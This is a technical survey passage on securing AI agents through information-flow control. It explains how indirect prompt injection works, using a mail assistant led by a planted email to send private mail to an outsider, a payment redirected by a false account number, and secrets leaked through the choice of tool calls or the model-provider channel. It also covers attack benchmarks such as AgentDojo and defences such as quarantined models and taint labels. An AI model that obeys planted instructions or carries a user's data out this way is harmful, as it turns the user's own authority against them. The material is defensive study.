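# Controlling what an AI agent is shown: information flow and the security of authorised agents

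## Two ways to limit an agent: what it may do and what it is shown

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are programs that let the model read data or change things outside itself, such as by searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a bill. The agent acts with somebody's authority, usually that of the person who gave it the task, so the people who deploy it need to limit the damage it could do. They can use two kinds of control. Action limits are rules on which tools and resources an agent may use, regardless of what it has read. Controls on exposure govern which text and data enter the model, and what may happen as a result.

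Action limits are the more familiar kind, and include passwords, access tokens and file permissions. But an agent can be misused without exceeding them. A language model receives its instructions in the same form as the material it reads, so an outsider who can put text in front of an agent, for instance by writing to its user, can sometimes steer it. Each step the agent then takes may be within its permissions. Private data raises a similar problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *PlanTwin* that sandboxes and permission systems mostly control what an agent can do, and that the model still receives everything raw inside the approved area. They treat control over actions and control over what the model observes as independent, so a designer can combine them.

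### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the loop in its usual form.

1. The developer writes general instructions and the user adds a request. The application sends both to the model, along with a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces a sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. They amount either to an answer in prose or to a request to call a tool with particular arguments.
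3. The application runs the tool. The model has only proposed the call, and the application is free to refuse it.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The rounds continue until the model returns an answer and no tool request.

The model's context is all the text it receives in one round. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call. In a simple agent, the planner is just the model working from the full history.

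*PROVISO* (2026) describes the loop in one line of notation. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$ of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and the model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the whole history: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The history includes both the user's request and a web page the agent fetched two steps ago, and the expression does not mark which of them is an instruction.

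In each round, a developer can intervene before the application runs the proposed call and again before it passes the result to the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on these two points. Its software, a simplified version of a system at the company Redpanda Data, checks each call before it runs, then filters records, removes fields and masks values in the result before the model receives it.

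### Why planted text can work as an instruction

Each message in the conversation has a role, which shows whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. But before each round the application joins all the messages into a single string, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an old fault in websites. Programmers used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model allows no such separation because, in David C's words, "there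 is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around untrusted text, train the model to prioritise its proper instructions, or scan for suspicious passages, but David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, goes a little further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model.

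The resulting attack is called prompt injection, and it comes in two forms. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, define direct injection as malicious instructions in the input submitted to the model, typically through the user's prompt. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working on a task, such as an email, a web page, a file or the output of a tool. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve it. Direct injection is an attack by the user on the system, whereas indirect injection turns an honest user's agent against that user and doesn't require the attacker to have access to the system.

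### A mail assistant with permission to send

Costa and colleagues illustrate their ideas with an office assistant that has three tools. `read_emails` returns messages from the user's mailbox, `send_message` sends a message, and `set_event` adds a calendar entry. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails is from an outsider and contains an instruction to send some of her private mail to his own address.

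The first round goes as the user intended. The model proposes `read_emails`, the application runs it, and the messages, including the outsider's, are added to the context alongside her request. In the next round, the model might propose sending the summary to the manager. It might also propose sending private mail to the outsider (the planted send). An ordinary permission check allows both, because it tests only whether this assistant, working for this user, is allowed to call `send_message`. The user gave that permission deliberately, since the assistant could not do the job without it.

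Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish permissions from grants. A permission is one operation that a policy allows. A grant is the part of a user's authority that she delegates for a given task, under stated conditions. The planted send falls within the permission but outside the grant. Zhou and Zhang add that material an agent encounters during the task can inform a decision without authorising anything. A trusted directory may properly supply the manager's address, but an email that names a further recipient does not authorise sending to that recipient, and a check on the tool's name cannot distinguish the two cases.

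### The confused deputy

The fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the file, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

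The user had no licence to write in SYSX, but the compiler did, and it made the request. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the person who invoked it and the licence attached to its directory, and could not tie a particular write to one or the other. He considers the obvious patches and rejects each of them. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, for example, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output there. His remedy is the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, but would have none to give it for the billing file.

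The mail assistant is in the compiler's position. It holds the user's right to send mail, and an outsider without that right supplies the destination. Hardy's compiler had the name of the statistics file built in and received the name of the debugging file from the user through a known slot, so an engineer could at least find where the two kinds of authority met. The assistant's case is worse, because the user's wishes and the outsider's arrive in its context as one text. David C therefore thinks that designers can repair a classical confused deputy but should treat a language model as "inherently confusable" and work on limiting the damage. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give a formal account of what it takes for a program to be free of such attacks and connect it to integrity in the flow of information. That connection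 shifts attention from the rights a program holds to the data that determined how it used them.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call the modern version the hijacked authorised agent. They write about supercomputing clusters, where agents have begun to run analyses for scientists. A rogue agent without valid credentials fails at authentication, they say, and authorisation constrains an adversarial one. A hijacked agent passes both, because its credentials are real and its user may indeed read those files. They list four properties that make it dangerous:

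- It inherits the user's full credentials.
- It can reach every project the user belongs to, since shared file systems tend to follow users and not projects.
- Its activity looks like ordinary work.
- It can carry data out through the encrypted connection to its own model provider, which the cluster has to leave open.

Hardy's compiler also had borrowed credentials and an innocent appearance, but the outlet through the model provider is new. Isolation does not settle the matter either. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sandbox gives the operator a place to stop an agent's effects but does not determine which ones to stop.

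### Three regimes for one request

Under fixed permissions, the operator decides in advance which tools and resources the assistant may use, and nothing the assistant reads changes that decision. *AC4A* (2026) is a system of this type. It intercepts each call that an agent makes to a program or a web page, and allows the call only if the user has explicitly granted permission for the resource. An assistant with no tool for paying invoices will not pay one, however persuasive the planted text. Fixed permissions do not stop the send that the planted text requests, and *AC4A* does not claim otherwise. It presents access control as necessary for other defences but unable by itself to remove the attacks they address.

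A narrower permission that allowed only the manager as recipient would block the planted send. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a designer can narrow a permission, including the tools on offer, the need for a tool at the current step, the arguments of the call, as in this example, and the amount of data that comes back. But somebody has to write a different rule for each request, or a program has to derive it from the user's words, and the paper warns that such derivation can be ambiguous. A standing list of approved recipients avoids this work but is weaker, because the outsider's text could still make the agent send private mail to a colleague who is on the list and should not see it.

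With shrinking permissions, an agent starts with full permissions and loses some once it has read certain data. David C relays a short version of the idea from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the assistant has none either after it calls `read_emails`. Costa and colleagues turn this into a mechanical rule by giving every message in the conversation an integrity label, which shows whether the content comes from a trusted source or could be an attacker's work. The system passes the label on to whatever the model produces from that content, which is called taint tracking, and allows a call with consequences only if no untrusted label has reached it.

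The rule now blocks the planted send whether or not the model was fooled, which is the main attraction of the approach. Unfortunately, it also blocks sending the summary, because both proposals came from a context that contains a stranger's text and the rule cannot tell them apart. The assistant could still show the summary on screen for the user to send herself, because Costa and colleagues do not count an answer to the user as an action with consequences. Even then, the stranger's text may have distorted the summary.

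Hempel and colleagues make the refusal less strict. Their monitor allows an effect when its values come from trusted sources and the policy permits its destination. It holds doubtful effects while the agent continues, until a person or another language model can judge them in light of what the agent did next. An email can be held this way because the agent needs only a placeholder receipt to continue, but a request cannot be held if the agent needs the actual reply. The judge could also be influenced by the untrusted content, which it too reads, so Hempel and colleagues let it decide only the cases that the policy leaves open.

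The remaining regime keeps the emails away from the planner altogether. In the version by Costa and colleagues, the request runs like this:

1. The application runs `read_emails` and stores the untrusted text under a name, `#read_emails_0`. The planner receives only the name.
2. The planner passes that name to a quarantined model, a second language model without tools, and requests a summary. The application stores the answer as `#query_llm_0`.
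3. The planner proposes `send_message` to the manager with `#query_llm_0` as the body, and the application fills in the text at the last moment.

The choice of tool and recipient now depends only on the user's request. A model still reads the planted instruction, but that model cannot send anything. The manager gets a summary and the outsider gets nothing. Neither of the other regimes achieved this without a rule written for this specific case.

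Costa and colleagues concede that an email could still induce the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the manager would receive. Girrens and Wang give a case with higher stakes, in which a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains the attacker's account number. Every step of the plan is correct. The attack needs no instruction, only a false value that passes from a document into a payment, and it can lie dormant if the agent stores the invoice one day and pays it the next. Hiding emails also doesn't protect against a malicious tool supplier, since a planner normally reads the names and descriptions of its tools, and the supplier can write those.

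Hiding content also limits what the assistant can do. Suppose the user asks it to add a meeting to the calendar if one of these emails proposes one. A planner that receives only names cannot tell whether to call `set_event`. Costa and colleagues let the quarantined model give the planner a yes or a no, reasoning that a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack, and then extract the date and participants for the call. The outsider can therefore put an entry of his choosing in the calendar, but he cannot make the planner do anything else. A request to carry out today's items on a to-do list is harder to handle, because the list determines which tools the planner needs. Girrens and Wang use a stricter design, in which the planner runs once per request, before any tool runs, and never gets a result back for a second attempt.

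### Text that corrupts and secrets that leak

The problems discussed so far come from text that enters the context and corrupts a decision. Confidential data that enters the context can also leave again. Information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels before the data may affect an action or leave the system, treats these as separate problems. Girrens and Wang trace this division to two older models of computer security. In the Bell–LaPadula model, sensitive data must not flow to a destination without the right to receive it. Confidentiality labels, which record who may read a piece of data, serve this purpose. Integrity labels serve the purpose of the Biba model, which is to keep low-trust data from influencing actions that require high trust.

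Messages in a mailbox need separate labels for trustworthiness and secrecy. A note from the personnel department about salaries is trustworthy and secret. A newsletter is public, and anybody might have written it. A stranger's complaint can be both untrusted and private.

An agent can leak a secret without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise the issues of one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. Even an issue the agent needs to read may have a secret in its description. Reading the issue puts the secret into the agent's context, and the agent can then reveal it in an ordinary, permitted message. Their solution, exposure control, removes the secret from the data returned to the agent and lets the harmless remainder through. Withholding the whole record would also protect the secret, but might prevent the agent from giving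 a useful answer.

Measures against corruption do not prevent this. The mail assistant that never shows an email to its planner can still deliver the salary note to the manager, inside a summary that the planner has not seen. Likewise, measures against leaks do not stop all corruption. Costa and colleagues have a rule that permits a message only if every recipient may read all the data that went into it, so the outsider cannot receive the private mail. But they point out that the rule alone only limits the effect of injection and does not prevent it. The outsider's text could still lead the assistant to send the manager a false report.

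Limits on an agent's actions partly protect secrets, because an agent cannot pass on information it cannot reach. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, calls access control the primary control because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. But this assistant has to read the mail, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a sandbox does not constrain how an agent uses information it can legitimately access.

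Researchers also disagree about when a leak has happened. Yu and colleagues assume that the model provider might be curious, so they count a secret as leaked as soon as it appears in the context of a cloud model. Costa and colleagues assume that no adversary can observe what passes between the application and the model, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Under those assumptions, a secret in the context is still safe, and what matters is where it goes next. A company that sends its mail to an outside model has to decide which assumptions fit its situation before it can say what a defence has protected.

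Millstone and colleagues use the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. They advise removing or gating one of these instead of relying on the model to recognise bad intent. The mail assistant needs all three. Its mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and it could not carry out the request without `send_message`. The control therefore has to go on the path from reading to sending.

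## Theory: what tracking information can and cannot guarantee

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have studied how information moves from what a program reads to what it sends. Much of their work applies to agents, but they had in mind programs whose steps an engineer can inspect, unlike those of a language model.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs another party's program on his own data. Designers already knew how to keep such a program out of files the customer had not opened to it. It is harder to stop the program from leaking the files he did open. A tax program, for example, needs the customer's income, and it can save a copy of that figure where the program's owner will find it. Lampson adds that the customer would probably never know, because a leak, unlike a wrong calculation, usually leaves no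 evidence.

Lampson sorts possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and anything else the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner has a right to receive, such as the bill, which could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. Covert channels are side effects. For instance, the program could vary its load on the machine, and a second program could decode the pattern from the machine's speed. Cutting the program off completely would close all of these channels, but Lampson considers that impractical. He suggests that the customer should determine whatever goes into the legitimate and covert channels or, if that is too burdensome, accept some leakage and limit its rate.

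*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a present-day equivalent, in which a coding agent needs a secret key to upload software to a particular server. The developer wants the key to go only to that server, but access control can either grant the agent the key or refuse it. The mail assistant poses the same problem because it is authorised both to read the user's mail and to send messages that could disclose it. Lampson worried about a program with a dishonest owner, but the mail assistant can receive hostile instructions in the mail even if its developer is honest.

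### Rules for secrecy and integrity

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observes that most access control governs immediate access to an object and ignores where the information can go afterwards. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, had begun a line of work at MITRE, an American research organisation, that built the missing restriction into the access rules. Their model assigns a level, such as unclassified or top secret, to every file and every running process. In its developed form, it lets a process read a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own, and write to a file only if the file's level is no lower. So for a process $p$ that reads $a$ and writes $b$:

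$$\mathrm{level}(a) \le \mathrm{level}(p) \le \mathrm{level}(b)$$

The rule on reading works like a security clearance. The rule on writing covers the tax program, because a process running at a secret level cannot write to a public file, whatever the program's author intended.

Biba's model (1977) protects trustworthiness with the same rules turned upside down. A process may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to files that are no more trustworthy than itself:

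$$\mathrm{integrity}(b) \le \mathrm{integrity}(p) \le \mathrm{integrity}(a)$$

Applied strictly, this rule would forbid a trusted mail assistant from opening a stranger's email. The alternative is to let a process's level change with what it reads. Denning allows for this by letting a process's class depend on what it has already accessed. An agent with shrinking permissions works on the same principle.

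Denning herself supplied the general structure into which such rules fit, and Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, presents her axioms as the theoretical foundation for the whole family. Every object has a security class. The relation $A \to B$ means that information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$, and the operator $\oplus$ gives the class of a result that draws on several inputs. A value computed from $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ may go into $b$ only if

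$$\mathrm{class}(a_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus \mathrm{class}(a_n) \to \mathrm{class}(b)$$

She argues that the classes must form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound, or join. If data may go from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, forbidding the direct route from $a$ to $c$ would be inconsistent, since a program could copy the data in two steps. A result must also be at least as restricted as each of its inputs, or a program could release a secret number by adding zero to it. In one of her examples, the classes are sets of categories of personal records, and a result that draws on medical and financial records may go only into an object marked for both.

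Because permitted flows are transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure by itself. A monitor can therefore check an agent's tool calls one at a time, without predicting the whole run.

Denning says the main difficulty is detecting every operation that moves information, because a program can move it without copying anything. Suppose $b$ starts at 1 and the program contains the line `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Anyone who reads $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and she calls a direct transfer such as `b := a` an explicit flow. She describes Fenton's remedy, an abstract machine that labels the program's current position as well as its data. When the program branches on a secret, the position becomes secret too, and the machine refuses to write to anything public until the branch ends.

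### Noninterference

The Bell–LaPadula model describes mechanisms for preventing illegal information flows but doesn't define what it means for a system to have none, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition in 1982 and called it noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later sees.

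For a program $F$ that turns one state of stored data into another, write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two states agree on everything public. Noninterference requires, for every pair of states,

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; F(d_1) =_L F(d_2)$$

In other words, changing the secrets must not change anything an outsider could observe. This definition automatically covers implicit flows. In Denning's example, changing the secret $a$ from 0 to 1 changes the final value of $b$, so the program violates the definition if $b$ is public. The corresponding definition for integrity requires that changing the untrusted data not change anything that should be trustworthy.

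Noninterference is hard to enforce while a program runs, because it is a property of pairs of runs and a monitor can examine only one. To be safe, the monitor has to block any behaviour that might have been different if the secrets had been different.

### How labels spread through an agent

Costa and colleagues carry this machinery over to the agent loop. In their simplest version, a label has two parts. The integrity part is $T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted, and the confidentiality part is $L$ for public or $H$ for secret (low and high confidentiality). The order is $T \sqsubseteq U$ and $L \sqsubseteq H$, which means that data may move towards "untrusted" and "secret" but not back. The join, written $\sqcup$, takes the more restrictive value in each part. If a model combines the personnel department's salary note with a newsletter that anybody might have written, the result is both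 untrusted and secret:

$$(T, H) \sqcup (U, L) = (U, H)$$

The labels then spread in four steps.

1. A tool returns data with the labels of its source. A label can cover the whole result or a single field, such as the body of an email.
2. The model's response gets the join of the labels on everything the model received, including all earlier messages and the tool descriptions.
3. If the response proposes a tool call, the choice of tool takes the response's label, and so do the arguments that the model wrote out. An argument that the application fills in from storage keeps its own label.
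4. The application checks the call against its policy. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on all stored data that the tool may read. Any stored data that the tool may change gets the same label.

The last step deals with storage channels of the kind Lampson described. If the assistant saves private mail as a draft and opens the draft an hour later, the text comes back labelled secret.

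### A calculation with readers

Most documents in an office are private to some group of people, so a division into public and secret is too coarse. Costa and colleagues therefore also use confidentiality labels that list the permitted readers. The join of two of these labels is their intersection, because a person should see a result only if they may see everything that went into it. Integrity labels can similarly list possible authors, but their join is the union, since any of the authors could have influenced the result.

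Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, works through an example. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered messages in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no right to know them yet. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply has the label

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

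Marco is not in this set, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own initiative. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the label would have been $\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}, \text{Marco}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\}$, and the agent could have answered him.

This case has no attacker, and the rule prevents a leak that the model might have caused simply by answering Marco's question. But the label does not depend on what the reply says. Once the agent has read Priya's message, even a note to Marco that only confirms a meeting on Thursday has the label $\{\text{Alex}\}$. The agent could not answer Priya either, because she may not read Marco's message. Labels thus tend to grow more restrictive as an agent reads more, which researchers call label creep.

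### Two policies and the gaps they leave

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies that use these labels. The first applies to consequential calls, and permits one only if everything behind it is trusted. If $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool and $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, the condition is

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n = (T, \cdot)$$

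where the dot stands for any confidentiality label. The second policy lets data go only to permitted readers. If an argument has the permitted readers $S$, and the people who can read the channel are $R$ (the recipients of an email, for example), the condition is $R \subseteq S$.

Under the first policy alone, an assistant that has read only trusted material may send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues relate this to robust declassification, the principle that a system may release secrets as long as an attacker cannot cause the release. They reason that if nothing untrusted has entered the context, one can assume the release was intentional. This assumption seems too strong, since they also acknowledge that a model can misread the user or make unnecessary calls even when all its data is trusted. For example, the policy would not stop a model that picks the wrong one of two similar names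 from a trusted directory.

The second policy would catch that mistake if the wrong person has no right to the data. But as the false report to the manager showed, it does not protect the agent's decisions. If planted text leads the assistant to delete next week's meetings, the policy on readers allows the call because it sends no data to anyone.

Combining the two policies gives a much stronger guarantee for calls that send data out, but it is too strict for the mail assistant. A quarantined model's summary of a stranger's email is untrusted, so the first policy as written would block sending it to the manager. Costa and colleagues therefore also consider a looser version, in which the choice of `send_message` and the recipient must be trusted but the body need not be.

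Microsoft combines the policies differently for posts to a chat channel. The agent may post if its context is trusted or if every member of the channel has the right to read the content. Otherwise it must ask the user. An outsider therefore cannot make the agent release a secret without the user's approval, but planted text could still make it post something misleading to colleagues who have the right to read the content. The article also asserts that a policy against any untrusted influence on consequential actions "closes off prompt injection". That is true at most of the first policy in its strict form, and only for tool calls that the operator has classed as consequential.

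Neither policy covers a call that the agent fails to make. If a stranger's text reaches the planner and causes it to leave out a warning to the manager, the policies have nothing to check. Information still flows through the missing call, as it does in Denning's line of code when the assignment does not run.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues do not claim that their label tracking achieves noninterference. They claim a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which they take from a 2016 paper by Schoepe and colleagues. Each run of an agent follows a path, meaning a particular sequence of tool calls, and $g$ denotes the combined effect of that path on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that for every path that the agent can take from a state $d_1$, and for every state $d_2$,

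$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The formula differs from noninterference only in using $g$ instead of $F$. Noninterference reruns the agent on $d_2$, where different secrets may lead it to make different calls. Explicit secrecy keeps the calls fixed and tests whether they would have written different public data on $d_2$. A tool that copies the newest private email to a public web page fails this test, because it would have published different text if the email had been different.

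Explicit secrecy does not rule out leaks through the choice of call. Suppose a confidential note says whether the Leeds or Lyon office will close, and the user asks an agent to look up the employment rules for that office. The agent has two tools that take no arguments. One opens a fixed public web page about Leeds, and the other opens one about Lyon. The agent reads the note and opens the Leeds page. Explicit secrecy holds, because the call contains no secret for the policy on readers to check and would have had the same effect whatever the note said. But the website's owner can see in the visitor statistics that somebody at the company opened the Leeds page, and may guess which office will close. Noninterference fails, because the agent would have opened the Lyon page if the note had named Lyon.

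A choice between two tools reveals one bit. With eight tools, each call could reveal up to three bits, so five calls could convey a four-digit PIN. An attacker would have to steer the planner into making such a sequence of calls. The first policy checks the label on the choice of tool, so it can prevent this, but only if the operator counts opening a web page as consequential. The policy on readers checks only the arguments, so it would miss this leak.

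Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy because enforcing noninterference would prevent too much useful work. They argue that, in practice, an agent that had called a tool that may read a secret could no longer call any tool that may write something public. After fetching the user's mail, the mail assistant could not send an outsider even a standard notice about opening hours. Label tracking allows the notice as long as no secret has entered the planner's context or the notice itself. They add that the same compromise is found in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones. Their model also leaves out leaks through timing or the size of network packets, which are covert channels in Lampson's sense.

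Read literally, the formal definition is weaker than the mechanism it describes, because it treats the arguments of each call as constants when computing $g$. If one tool reads a secret into the conversation and the model copies it into the arguments of a second tool, repeating the same calls on other data writes the same text, so the definition detects no leak. The labels do catch this case, because both messages and stored data carry them. For secrets that pass through the model, protection therefore comes from the labelling rules and the policy on readers, and explicit secrecy in this form adds little assurance.

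Girrens and Wang also try to cover some implicit flows. Their planner fixes the whole plan in advance, including its branches, so a checker can find each decision that depends on secret or untrusted data and label the steps that follow from it, much as Fenton's machine did.

### Which tasks require the planner to see results

Whether the first policy gets in the way depends on the task. Costa and colleagues define a task as a user's request, a list of tools and a set $D$ of possible states of the stored data. For each state $d$, let $A(d)$ be the set of action sequences, meaning tool calls and a final answer, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

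$$\bigcap_{d \in D} A(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Otherwise it is data-dependent.

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent. The planner calls `read_emails` and then `send_message`, referring to the stored emails by name, so the same two calls work for any mailbox. Sending a summary is also data-independent if the tools include a quarantined model to write it. The earlier request to add a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one is data-dependent, because the agent should call `set_event` only if the mailbox contains a proposal, so no single sequence of calls is right for every mailbox.

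For a data-independent task, the planner could write down every call before any tool has run, so it loses nothing if the application hides the results. For a data-dependent task, the planner needs some information from the results, or it can only guess which calls to make. If that information comes from an untrusted source, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the first policy blocks the consequential call that the user asked for.

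Endorsement is a deliberate exception that lets untrusted data, such as the quarantined model's yes or no about a meeting, influence an action. Costa and colleagues make the exception depend on how much information the data can carry. They add a data type to the label and order the types by capacity, with a yes or no at the bottom, a choice from a fixed list above it and free text at the top. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

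Because the definition includes the list of tools, a developer can move a task from one category to the other by changing the tools. The calendar task would become data-independent if a single tool searched the mailbox for proposals and entered any meeting it found. Strangers' text would still determine whether a meeting appeared, but the decision would happen inside the tool, which a check on the planner's context does not cover.

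### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with labels or that the system can infer them. For instance, they infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but note that people may have shared it more widely. Labels that are too strict in this way only cause unnecessary refusals, but a label that is too permissive, such as a trusted label on a stranger's text, removes the protection without warning. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection in it, but caution that relying on fallible detectors can weaken the guarantee. For tools that come without labelling rules, Microsoft suggests cautiously assuming that every argument may flow into the result, labelling results from the open web as untrusted, and labelling results from tools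 that require a login as private.

Costa and colleagues also treat the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted and public by default. If a user pastes a web page into her request, its text is therefore treated as trusted, and a password she types there is treated as public, unless the application labels them differently. Girrens and Wang do not accept this assumption for tool descriptions, because a malicious supplier may have written them.

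Finally, the application has to check every call that can have an effect, because any call that bypasses the checker also bypasses the labels. The checker needs accurate information about what each tool reads and writes. Christodorescu and colleagues think that many current agents offer no good place for such a check. For example, an agent that operates a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is of little use unless the checker can determine what a given click will do.

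### Why labels cannot follow data through a language model

In the programs that Denning studied, an engineer can see from an assignment such as `c := a + b` that $c$ depends on $a$ and $b$, and can find any other dependence by looking at the branches that led to that line. A language model has no comparable statements to inspect. It computes each new token from the whole context through a very large number of numerical operations, and any part of the text may affect the result. Even if a reply does not mention the third email, that email may have influenced it, for example by changing the recipient or causing the model to leave something out.

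Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to track labels through a model with any precision. They say that for now one can only assume that an output depends on every input and give it all their labels. This is safe, but data soon acquires every label in the system, and the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. Some researchers have tried to narrow the label by regenerating the response from a smaller set of messages.

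Better training would not remove the difficulty. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model can act on data only if that data influences its later outputs. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could copy a harmful example from a tool's documentation, so its output would still need the untrusted label.

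## Attack experiments: how often planted text changes what an agent does

The label rules treat all untrusted text as able to redirect the agent that reads it. How often it does so depends largely on the model, and researchers measure this by attacking agents in simulated environments. They give an agent a legitimate task, plant an instruction where the agent will read it, and check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved his goal. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed.

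### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test that researchers still use widely. It simulates an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel agency. Each environment holds invented data that the agent's tools can read and change. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 goals for the attacker, which Debenedetti and colleagues call injection tasks. Slack has 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the first version had

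$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

test cases. The number has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In one of the bank cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that she has saved as a file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The case runs as follows:

1. AgentDojo sets up the account and puts the attacker's text in a place that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will read during the user's task.
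2. The agent receives the request and calls tools until it considers the task finished. Its payments change the simulated account.
3. One function checks whether the agent paid the bill, by looking at its answer and at the account before and after. A second function checks whether the attacker got his money.

Both functions are ordinary code. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

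AgentDojo reports three figures because the agent can pass both checks, either one or neither. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. The third figure is the attack success rate.

### What the checks misjudge

A yes-or-no check counts partial success as failure. One travel task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did only one of the two, so the attack scored 0%, even though an unwanted hotel booking alone would harm the user.

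The checks also make incompetent models look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the planted text had diverted them. AgentDojo partly addresses this by also running each injection task as an ordinary user request. A model's low attack success rate is stronger evidence that it resists attacks if it can do the same task when its user asks for it.

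Another weakness is the choice of tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent has to plan as it goes. A defence that made an agent ignore every third-party instruction could do well in many AgentDojo cases but would fail these tasks.

The first scores, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. No model solved more than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. The strongest single attack message succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases overall and in 92% of cases in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned.

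### Defences inside and around the model

Developers have tried several ways to lower these rates without changing the flow of information. One is to train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text returned by a tool cannot override either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version in which an automated attacker, GPT-Red, produces attacks during training, and the main model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

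Developers can also mark untrusted text with a method called spotlighting, in which the application puts markers around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the request is the last thing the model reads.

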